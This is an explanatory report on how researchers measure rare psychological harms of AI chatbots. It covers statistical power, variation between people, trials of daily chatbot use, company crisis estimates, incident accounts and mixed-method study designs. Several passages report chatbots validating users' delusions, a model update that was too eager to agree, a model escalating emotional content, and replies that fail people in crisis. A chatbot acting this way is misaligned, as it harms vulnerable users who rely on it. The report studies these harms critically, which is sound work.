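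Showing that the system caused rare events is even harder, since some would have happened anyway. If a chatbot raised the rate of a harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

Comparing the group most likely to be harmed with everyone else takes far more data than estimating an average effect. Suppose half the participants live alone. The effect on each half is estimated from half the data, so its standard error is √2 times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again, making it twice the overall one. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference between the halves as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people, and detecting a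 difference half as large takes sixteen times as many.

Unequal groups make this worse. In the previous section's reweighting example, loneliness rose by 6 points among the 80 participants who lived alone and by 1 point among the 320 who lived with others. The difference of 5 points has a standard error of 2.5, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 9.9 points. The most important fact about the chatbot, that loneliness rose more among people who lived alone, would be barely distinguishable from chance. *Heterogeneity*, a guide to trial design, attributes the usual focus on average effects partly to the sample sizes researchers have had.

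### Does a small effect matter?

Some psychologists argue that a small average effect in a trial could be important in everyday life, where people meet the cause repeatedly. Robert Abelson made the classic case for this in 1985, using baseball. Batting skill explains only about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a player gets a hit in a single turn at bat, but it makes a large difference to the team over a season of hundreds of turns.

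David Funder and Daniel Ozer revived the argument in 2019. Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Peter Rentfrow went further in 2021, calling small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology. They argued that small effects can add up over time or across large populations.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues accept that small effects can matter but object to how researchers were using the argument. By February 2022, 48 articles had cited Götz and his co-authors, and 31 of them did so to justify calling some effect important. None considered any reason why the effect might not matter.

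An effect can shrink or disappear for several reasons. People get used to things, so the hundredth exposure may do less than the first. They may also push back when they notice that someone is trying to change their views. Their moods tend to return to their usual level after a change in circumstances. The setting can also cancel an effect. Research with middle-class couples led to marriage programmes that the United States tried out in poorer populations. The programmes had positive effects at one site, no effect at six and negative effects at one.

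Other mechanisms make effects larger. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages encouraging people to vote also affected whether the recipients' close friends voted, so an estimate based only on the recipients would have been too low. Anvari and colleagues ask researchers to state which mechanisms they expect, and why those that increase the effect would outweigh those that reduce it.

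The total effect of repeated use depends heavily on whether the daily effects fade. Suppose each day's conversation with a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.02 SD. If nothing fades, the total is 0.56 SD after 28 days and an implausible 7.3 SD after a year. If a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each day, the total is 0.19 SD after 28 days and never exceeds 0.2 SD, the level at which each day's loss would equal each day's gain. Researchers could distinguish these two cases by measuring loneliness every week in a month-long trial, so they don't need to assume either.

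The argument from scale is different, because multiplying by the number of users changes the total harm but not the effect on each person. In the example with a threshold at 3 SD, a shift of 0.1 SD produces about 520 more serious cases per million people, or 52,000 among 100 million users. This total is valid if the shift is real and applies to all of those users. If the estimate of 0.1 SD has a wide margin of error, so does the total. Small benefits also add up, so a fair calculation has to include them.

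Maximilian Primbs, Charlotte Pennington and colleagues raised a related objection in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (2022). They warned that researchers could use the argument as a "blanket justification" for any small effect, and recommended comparing effects with one another instead of calling them small or large in isolation.

### The precedent of teenagers and social media

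Researchers have already had this argument about digital technology, which hundreds of millions of young people use. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an analysis of three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and the United Kingdom. Orben also presents the analysis in *Improving Transparency*. Such surveys contain many measures of technology use and well-being, and the result may depend on which ones analysts choose. Orben and Przybylski therefore used specification curve analysis, in which researchers run every analysis they could reasonably have chosen.

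Teenagers who used more technology tended to have lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. Orben and Przybylski thought this was probably too small to justify changing policy. According to Cosmos' *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes*, they also found that the association with mental health was on average 4.3 times more negative for bullying than for technology use, and that the association for regularly eating potatoes was comparable to that for technology use.

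Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020). *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, is the fullest recent version of their case. It argues that researchers understate the harm by combining different technologies, outcomes and groups of people. It instead cites a finding from the British survey that Orben and Przybylski also used. In that survey, 14-year-olds who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to qualify as depressed as those who used it for less than an hour. For girls, the ratio was 2.65.

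"At most 0.4%" and "twice as likely" can both describe the same data. Suppose 10% of teenagers are heavy users, and 10% of heavy users are depressed compared with 5% of everyone else. Heavy use then explains about 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed. The percentage is small because most teenagers are not heavy users and most depressed teenagers are depressed for other reasons. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for depression in 0.5% of all teenagers, or 5,000 in every million.

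Neither number shows that it did. Odgers (2024) points out that most of the data are correlational, and that young people who already have mental-health problems may use social media more, or differently. In response, After Babel cites studies that follow teenagers over time and a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, in which cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. The experiments are better evidence of causation, but they involved mainly young adults, most lasted only a week or two, and their results are also averages.

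Not every study criticized for averaging different groups together did so. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025), replying to critics of a different analysis, deny the critics' claim that they reported one result for all years combined. Asking for separate results for each group is still sensible, because an average over light and heavy users doesn't measure the effect on heavy users alone.

### One teenager at a time

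In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 Dutch adolescents up to six times a day for a week how happy they felt and whether they had used social media in the past hour. On average, passive use, such as reading other people's posts, had no significant association with happiness. But when the researchers estimated the association for each teenager, they found that 46% felt better after passive use, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

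Later studies by the group were larger and had different results. *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) describes one with 387 adolescents and up to 126 questionnaires each. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which 479 adolescents filled in a diary every evening for 100 days. The effects in the table are standardised, and the cutoff is the smallest association the researchers counted as feeling better or worse.

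| Study | Average | Cutoff | Worse | No different | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens and colleagues, one week | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.10 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Study described by Valkenburg and colleagues, three weeks | 0.00 | 0.05 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Van der Wal and colleagues, 100 days | −0.08 | 0.05 | 64% | 24% | 11% |

The share of people who felt worse ranges from a tenth to nearly two-thirds across studies. This may be partly because Van der Wal and colleagues covered a different mix of apps from earlier studies. They found negative associations with happiness for TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, a slightly positive one for Snapchat and none for WhatsApp. They also asked about the whole day instead of the past hour, which might capture delayed harm or lead people to remember mainly the worst moments.

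The 64% figure also depends on the cutoff. If every teenager in the 100-day study had the average association of −0.08, all of them would count as worse off, since −0.08 is beyond the cutoff of −0.05. The 64% is therefore not evidence that a majority suffered badly. By a rough calculation, the average association amounts to about 1 point on a 100-point happiness scale for an extra hour and a half of use in a day.

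Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, criticise the whole approach, arguing that people always differ somewhat and that some of the variation is only noise. Percentages such as Beyens and colleagues' 46, 44 and 10 describe only the teenagers who took part, and the 10% who felt worse were six people.

Johannes and colleagues recommend estimating how much an effect varies across the population, then comparing that variation with an effect large enough to matter. Their example, from the 2020 study, is the association between happiness and five more minutes of passive Instagram use. It averaged 0.06 points on a 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.24 between people. The association should therefore lie between −0.41 and 0.53 points for 95% of people (0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.24). Johannes and colleagues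 call this range a **heterogeneity interval**. It resembles the prediction interval in the previous section, but covers differences between people instead of settings.

About 7 people in 100,000 would have an association of at least a full point in either direction, but that is a very demanding threshold for five minutes on Instagram. About 22% of people would differ from the average by more than 0.3 points. Johannes and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are a matter of judgement, so they want researchers to choose them before seeing the data.

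Valkenburg and colleagues reply that their newer method separates real variation from noise, and that they do set thresholds in advance. In the three-week study, 20% of adolescents had a negative association, but it was statistically significant for only 5%. They consider 5% a conservative estimate of the share harmed, which they calculate would be nearly four million young people in the United States.

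Even the 5% is uncertain. If there were no effect on any of the 387 people, ordinary significance tests would still classify about 2.5% as significantly worse off and 2.5% as significantly better off. The study found 5% worse off and 3% better off. Its method pulls extreme individual estimates towards the average, which should reduce false alarms, but some of the 5% may still be due to chance. The tests will also have missed some real effects, especially among teenagers who answered fewer questionnaires. Applying a result from Dutch schools to the United States also requires assuming that it holds there.

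The bounds on the share harmed still apply to these studies. They observe the same person with and without social media, but at different moments that nobody assigned at random. A quarrel, for example, may make a teenager both feel unhappy and scroll through Instagram. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure daily stresses or good experiences. Researchers could deal with this by randomly choosing each participant's days with and without an app, provided the effects wear off quickly. That would work for a bad mood but not for a lasting change or for suicide.

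The people who are vulnerable to harm may also change over time. *Changing or stable?* compared two three-week studies of the same adolescents, conducted six months apart with a COVID-19 lockdown in between. The effects of social media had changed for about half to two-thirds of them. A company that identifies its vulnerable users only once might therefore be protecting the wrong people six months later.

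### What to report besides the mean

Trials of AI systems can report several other results that make hidden harm easier to notice.

**Quantile effects** compare the same percentile in both groups. If the median score is the same but the 90th percentile is 5 points higher in the chatbot group, the high loneliness scores in that group extend further above the median. In the invented trial, if scores were normally distributed, the 90th percentile would be about 56 with the chatbot and 54 without it, the same 2-point gap as between the means. A quantile effect doesn't show how the chatbot affected any particular person, because the people at the 90th percentile with the chatbot might have been at a different percentile without it.

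The **variance ratio** is the variance of scores in one group divided by the variance in the other. If one group's spread is 10% wider, the ratio is 1.1² = 1.21. The invented trial had a ratio of 1, but with 200 people in each group, the true spread with the chatbot could plausibly be from 13% narrower to 15% wider. Detecting a 10% difference reliably would take about 860 people in each group. A ratio of 1 also does not prove that everyone responded alike, since a chatbot could make the least lonely people lonelier and the loneliest people less lonely without changing the overall spread.

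Researchers should choose a few subgroups before they see the results. If they test 20 unrelated subgroup differences and none is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 0.05 level. They should also report the estimated difference between groups with its confidence interval, because finding a significant effect among people who live alone and no significant effect among the rest does not show that the two effects differ.

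Researchers should report counts of severe events as well as an average. They should define these events in advance and state how many occurred in each group, how many people were at risk, how long those people were followed and how many dropped out. If no severe events occurred, researchers can report the upper limit from the rule of three. For the invented chatbot group, "no suicide attempts" would become "no suicide attempts among 200 people in four weeks, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%".

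## Rare psychological harm among chatbot users

Relatives, lawyers and journalists have described chatbot users who became dependent, developed delusions or died by suicide. Yet trials of daily chatbot use have mostly found small average effects on well-being. One explanation is that serious harm to a few people barely changes the averages. Another is that people who are already unwell use chatbots more and would have had the same crises without them.

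### Four trials of daily chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that MIT and OpenAI ran together. Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

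Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the final analysis. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, or returned a survey more than 72 hours late. Someone in a crisis could easily do any of these things, so the 981 may have been healthier than the full group that enrolled.

After adjustment for time spent chatting, the voice groups ended 0.03 to 0.04 points (about 0.05 SD) less lonely than the text group on a scale from 1 to 4. This difference is hard to interpret because the voice groups also chatted for longer, and adjusting for something that the assigned version changed can create or hide a difference. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely.

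People who chatted more each day were lonelier, spent less time with others and depended more on the chatbot. An increase of one standard deviation in daily chatting time was associated with 0.10 points more dependence on a 5-point scale. But the researchers didn't assign people to chat for longer, so lonelier people may have chosen to. There was also little heavy use to study, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline included any dependence that developed during that week.

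In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people online and assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games as a control. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

In Guingrich and Graziano's study, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had more impact on their relationships. The measure didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so a large improvement in family life scored the same as an equally large decline. The researchers also set out to test whether people with high loneliness or mental-health problems would report larger impacts. Only about 90 participants used Replika, and fewer were vulnerable, so finding no larger impact among the vulnerable users would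 not rule out serious harm to a few of them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of personalisation in which 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One version of the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and a third had no personal information. The researchers had excluded 82 people whose questionnaires were too empty or too uniform, and dropped anyone who missed a day.

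Participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. In a pilot, the researchers had noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. The change was responsible, but it removed a behaviour that might have harmed vulnerable users, so the trial is less informative about products that still behave this way.

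*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports the largest of the four trials. A sample of 2,028 adults, representative of the UK census, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They assigned this strength at random, whereas participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial chose how long to chat.

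*Tailored to you* reports that relationship-seeking behaviour affected some measures of attachment. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on social or emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

None of these trials could reliably detect harm to a small minority by comparing average outcomes. If a chatbot made 5% of people worse by one standard deviation (SD) and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by only 0.05 SD. The last column of the table gives the share of people a chatbot would have to harm this much, with everyone else unchanged, for a simple comparison of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

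| Trial | People | Length | Groups compared | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Text and one voice, about 327 each | 22% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Replika and word games, about 92 each | 41% |
| *Tailored to you* | 992 | 5 days | One personalised version and none, about 331 each | 22% |
| *Neural steering vectors* | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Two halves of the sample, 1,014 each | 12% |

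These figures are rough. Adjusting for starting scores could cut them by about half when those scores predict final scores well, as they did for loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Even then, a chatbot could seriously harm one user in a hundred without a detectable change in any of these averages.

Researchers can also count people who get much worse, but they often don't report doing so. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) covers 171 trials of mental-health apps, of which only 55 reported adverse events. If a paper mentions no crises, the researchers may not have looked for them.

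### How companies count users in distress

Companies have records of far more people than any trial includes. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025, it published estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. According to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*, about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

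By these estimates, if the trials' participants resembled ChatGPT's users, all four trials together would have included about three people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so researchers could have observed very few cases.

Companies produce such rates with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, rather than having people read hundreds of millions of conversations. Sharma and colleagues used two language models in turn to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A small model discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" using written definitions. A conversation counted as severe for distorted beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion. Dividing the number of severe conversations by the total gave a rate of 0.076%.

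Sharma and colleagues checked both models against human labels. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, and more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. Agreement within one level is a loose standard for measuring severe cases, because it includes cases where a person rated a conversation moderate and the model rated it severe, and the severe rate depends on that distinction.

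Small error rates matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else.

- It correctly flags 0.9 × 700 = 630 people.
- It wrongly flags 0.001 × 999,300, or about 999 people.
- The reported rate is 1,629 in a million, or 0.16%, more than twice the true 0.07%.

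About 61% of the people flagged would have no signs of psychosis. A classifier that had fewer false alarms but missed half the real cases would instead underestimate the rate. Readers need to know both error rates to interpret a figure such as 0.07%.

The rate also depends on whether the company counts users or messages. The Star (2025) reports OpenAI's estimates for both. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages, and signs of suicidal intent in 0.05%. These shares are lower than the shares of users because even a person in crisis sends many ordinary messages.

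The overall rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if vulnerable users were no better off.

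Even a perfect classifier would measure distress, not whether the chatbot caused it. Perhaps the same 1.2 million users (0.15%) would have been thinking about suicide that week if ChatGPT had never existed, in which case it caused none of their suicidal thoughts. It might also have prevented suicidal thoughts in other users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 (3%) said without being prompted that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Like OpenAI's rates, the survey doesn't show how people would have felt without the chatbot.

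Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by looking for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted following the chatbot's advice. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so. But some of the users they counted might have acted the same way without Claude. For example, a man who already believes his neighbours are spying on him may confront them whether or not a chatbot agrees.

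### 185 accounts of harm

People who believe a chatbot harmed them can describe what happened before and after the conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through its website. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90.

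Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 accounts (55%) described delusional beliefs. In 50 of these, the chatbot validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and 58 of the 102 involved grandiose beliefs. Across all the accounts, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four accounts written by people other than the user described a death by suicide.

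Among the 64 accounts that gave a duration, the median was 12 months of chatbot use, while the longest trial lasted four weeks. If delusions usually take months to develop, the trials were too short for them to appear, however many people took part.

Like other incident reports, the accounts don't include the total number of users, so the 55% is not a user's chance of becoming delusional. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning that cannot establish how common the harm is or what caused it.

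Among users who wrote about themselves, 52 of 95 (55%) reported a psychiatric diagnosis from before they used a chatbot. Only 32% of all the accounts mentioned one, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses, so the lower figure doesn't show that most of these people were well beforehand.

The raters also suspected that 45% of the accounts described a new mental illness. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The accounts therefore don't show reliably how often healthy people became ill.

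Where the date was known, the trouble had mostly begun between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too eager to agree with users. These changes may have contributed. Sharma and colleagues saw a rise in potentially harmful conversations in feedback from Claude users, especially after May. Growth in chatbot use, or a change in who sends feedback, could instead explain these patterns. The Human Line Project also opened its form in August 2025, when the events of that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

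Clinical records can supply the missing figure for how many people were at risk, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. The entry attributes worsening delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts to chatbots. To support that claim, researchers would need to compare patients who used chatbots with equally ill patients who did not, because psychiatric patients often get worse for other reasons.

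### Simulated users with psychiatric symptoms

Researchers can use simulated users to test whether chatbots respond worse to people who are already unwell. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between simulated users and nine chatbots. Each simulated user had symptoms of depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, and also had an aim, such as getting a false belief confirmed or getting permission to do something risky.

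A language model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and tended to rise as conversations went on. When the researchers simulated healthy adults with the same six aims, the chatbots' replies were significantly less concerning.

This suggests how a chatbot could harm a minority while leaving most users unaffected. Encouragement might help a healthy person start a project but make a manic person more reckless. The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the lowest possible score, GPT-5 averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest average. If the replies do harm people, a harm that depends so much on the model cannot be due entirely to the user.

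The audit cannot show that they do. The simulated patients also had instructions to draw out unsafe replies, so the scores, like those in Transluce's test of crisis replies, are mainly useful for comparing chatbots. When 27 clinicians rated some of the exchanges, their scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.49. The correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41. The automated scorer therefore agreed with clinicians about as closely as they agreed with each other, but clinicians often disagreed about which replies were concerning.

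Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, looked for similar differences in conversations with real people. In one part of the study, 110 participants talked to GPT-4.1 each week for four weeks. Over that time, the chatbot asked distressed participants fewer follow-up questions. When their distress came from within, the chatbot also challenged them less and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere.

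GPT-4.1 also asked fewer questions of people who had scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness questionnaires. Chu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and those people may have talked about different things. It is also unclear whether fewer questions hurt them, since a distressed person may need a referral instead. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots often fail to provide one.

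### What the published research can establish

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) covers 119 articles. It concludes that it is unclear how often the psychiatric, social and cognitive harms discussed in the conceptual literature occur, or how they affect users.

The kinds of study they found explain why. Of seven articles on psychosis, six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots' replies to simulated users. Of 29 articles on using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 scored replies to written cases or benchmark questions. There was more research on actual users for dependence, but 19 of the 36 articles were correlational studies that measured everything at one time. Such studies can find that dependent users are more depressed, but not whether the dependence or the depression came first.

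Only one of the 36 studies, the MIT and OpenAI trial, was an experiment. Diel and colleagues say it found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, a more cautious reading than the adjusted differences in the March 2025 paper suggest.

Even the existing rates of dependence are hard to compare. The review cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which 76% of 1,000 users had light to moderate dependence, about 500 times OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment. Both figures could be right, because a questionnaire about everyday reliance counts far more people than a search of chat logs for worrying attachment. Researchers have adapted many of these questionnaires from scales for smartphone or social-media addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical diagnoses of dependence on chatbots.

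The review excluded articles about benefits, so we can't use it to judge whether chatbots do more harm than good. Its conclusion that there are no good estimates of how often harm occurs is still convincing, because a search for articles about harm should have found such estimates if they existed.

### Were these users already unwell?

The two explanations can produce identical usage data. Suppose researchers follow 100,000 light users and 100,000 heavy users of a chatbot for a year. Among the light users, 5% were vulnerable from the start. These users have a 2% chance of a crisis and the other light users have a 0.1% chance, so about 195 light users have one. Among the heavy users, 575 have a crisis, nearly three times as many. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

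| Heavy users | Already unwell | Harmed by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share who were vulnerable from the start | 25% | 5% |
| Crisis rate among the vulnerable | 2% | 9.6% |
| Crisis rate among the others | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Crises per 100,000 | 575 | 575 |

In the first case, the chatbot caused no crises, and vulnerable people simply used it more. In the second, it caused 380 of the 575. Neither a company that counted only crises and hours of use nor a typical trial could tell the two cases apart. If heavy use did cause this much harm, a trial with 500 people in each group would have, on average, about three crises among the heavy users and one among the light users, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

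Several findings fit the view that distress comes first. Diel and colleagues describe a study in which Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is evidence about the usual order, but it is an average, so it could miss a small group whom dependence made much worse. The study also did not concern psychosis.

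The review also covers a meta-analysis of 21 papers, in which Dong and colleagues found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less human contact, which in turn predicts lower well-being. This could mean that AI companions displace friends, or that people who are losing friends turn to AI companions.

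In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a longer break from AI assistants reduced loneliness. This is better evidence that prior loneliness is not the whole explanation, but a modest change in loneliness is weak evidence about delusions or suicide.

For psychosis, the evidence does not yet favour either explanation. More than half of the people who wrote their own accounts for the Human Line Project had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. This fits the first explanation, but it fits the second equally well if chatbots mainly harm people who are already vulnerable. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's flattery and false statements to encourage delusions. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, argue against looking for a single cause, since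 mental illness arises from many genetic and environmental factors.

A chatbot can also seriously harm someone who would have become unwell anyway. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder would have had a three-week manic episode without a chatbot, but the chatbot's encouragement made it last eight weeks and she lost her savings as a result. A study that recorded only whether she had an episode would miss this harm, so researchers also need to measure how severe episodes are and how long they last.

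### Data that would separate the explanations

At a minimum, researchers need to measure people's mental health before they start using a chatbot heavily. Vulnerable heavy users have the same 2% crisis rate as vulnerable light users in the table's first case, and a much higher rate in the second. This comparison works only if researchers can identify the vulnerable people, but many of those who later develop psychosis have no diagnosis beforehand.

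Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing each person with themselves. With users' consent, they could link dated chat records to health records and check whether crises are more common after a person's heaviest weeks of use than after their lightest. Lasting differences between people, such as family history or childhood trauma, would not affect the comparison.

Early psychosis often disturbs sleep, and someone who is awake at night has more time to talk to a chatbot. Diel and colleagues note that people having a first episode of psychosis often use search engines early on to look up what they are experiencing. Heavy chatbot use may similarly be one of the first symptoms, so researchers would need to establish when symptoms began and count only the use before that date.

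A company could test more clearly whether a safety improvement, such as a model less inclined to agree with delusions, reduces crises by giving it to a random half of its users first. Both halves would contain about the same share of vulnerable people, so a lasting difference in crises would be due to the change. If signs of psychosis appear in 0.07% of users in a week, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 500,000 people in each half. That is far more people than an academic trial could enroll, but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* calls for independent long-term research and transparent monitoring of deployed chatbots. Outsiders could do much more of both if companies shared the results of these tests.

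Researchers would have to measure psychological harm using data from outside the conversations, such as hospital admissions. If a chatbot stopped agreeing with delusions, some users might stop mentioning them or switch to another company's product. The original company's records would then show fewer users with signs of psychosis, even if just as many people were ill.

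## Combining benchmarks, trials, usage data and interviews

A company's chat records can show that someone asked about halving a tablet, but seldom whether they did it. A trial can measure what people decide to do, but only in situations its designers thought to include. Researchers can fill these gaps by combining methods, especially if they decide in advance how they will use each result.

### What makes a design mixed

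In a **mixed-method design**, researchers plan in advance how they will combine quantitative evidence, such as error rates, with qualitative evidence, such as interviews. For example, interviews with patients might supply the questions for a benchmark of medical advice, or failures in a trial might determine whom to interview. If three teams instead work independently on the benchmark, the trial and the interviews, a reader can compare their papers but may find that they cover different medicines, models and kinds of patient.

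Greene, Caracelli and Graham (1989), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Mixed-Method Evaluation Designs*, identified five purposes for mixing methods. They started from the theoretical literature and refined their list by analysing 57 evaluations of educational and social programmes.

- **Triangulation:** measuring the same thing in different ways to see whether the results agree. A survey and a search of chat records might both estimate how often people ask about medicines.
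- **Complementarity:** using one method to clarify the results of another. Interviews might explain how people understood the advice they received in a trial.
- **Development:** using the results of one method to design the next.
- **Initiation:** looking for contradictions that raise new questions.
- **Expansion:** using different methods for different parts of a problem, such as a benchmark for a chatbot's replies and interviews for its effect on how patients talk to their doctors.

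EvalForward's *How are mixed methods used in programme evaluation?* (2023), which summarises a discussion among evaluators, reports that most contributors concentrated on triangulating data and overlooked the other purposes of combining methods. Agreement between methods can be misleading. If the same team writes a benchmark and the instructions for a simulated user, both tests may leave out the same important situation.

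### Three basic designs

John Creswell and Vicki Plano Clark's textbook made three mixed methods designs standard, though their chapter *Choosing a Mixed Methods Design* lists 15 classifications by different methodologists. *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* distinguishes the three designs by their aims.

In a **convergent design**, researchers collect quantitative and qualitative evidence, analyse them separately and compare the results. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluated 39 human-AI systems, describes a small study that collected both. Twelve professional journalists tried an older tool and AngleKindling, which suggests angles for news stories. In sessions of up to an hour, they rated the tools and answered interview questions. The ratings favoured AngleKindling, while the interviews revealed reasons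 for its failures and ways to improve it.

In an **explanatory sequential design**, researchers collect quantitative data first, then use qualitative methods to explain the results. Bean and colleagues did something similar when they read transcripts to find out why people using medical chatbots did so much worse than the models alone.

In an **exploratory sequential design**, researchers begin with interviews or observation, then use what they find to build a questionnaire, benchmark or experiment. This suits a new product, because researchers don't yet know what to measure.

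### How researchers join the results

Researchers can connect two parts of a study by using trial results to choose whom to interview. They can build one part from another, for example by taking a benchmark's prompts from interviews. They can also merge the results at the end. *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors*, a review of published studies, found that all of them combined their evidence in some way. Most merged it, typically during interpretation. In some studies, the researchers never explained why they had used both quantitative and qualitative evidence. Researchers who wait until interpretation to compare results can usually no longer ask participants about a surprising number.

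The usual tool for merging findings from different methods is a **joint display**, a table that sets them side by side with an interpretation of what they mean together. *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods* describes three relationships to look for: the qualitative results may confirm the quantitative ones, expand on them by covering a different aspect, or contradict them. *Applying mixed methods to pilot feasibility studies to inform intervention trials* warns against using the table only to check for agreement, since building it can also produce new explanations.

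### An invented case: changing a medicine dose

Suppose a chatbot company and a university team want to know whether chatbot advice leads people to take unsafe doses of their blood-pressure tablets. They begin with an exploratory sequence to find out what people ask the chatbot.

The company searches a million conversations and finds 2,000 in which someone asks about changing a dose. In 45% of these, the person has missed a tablet. In 30% the tablets are causing side effects, in 15% the supply is running low, and in 10% the person feels well and wants to stop.

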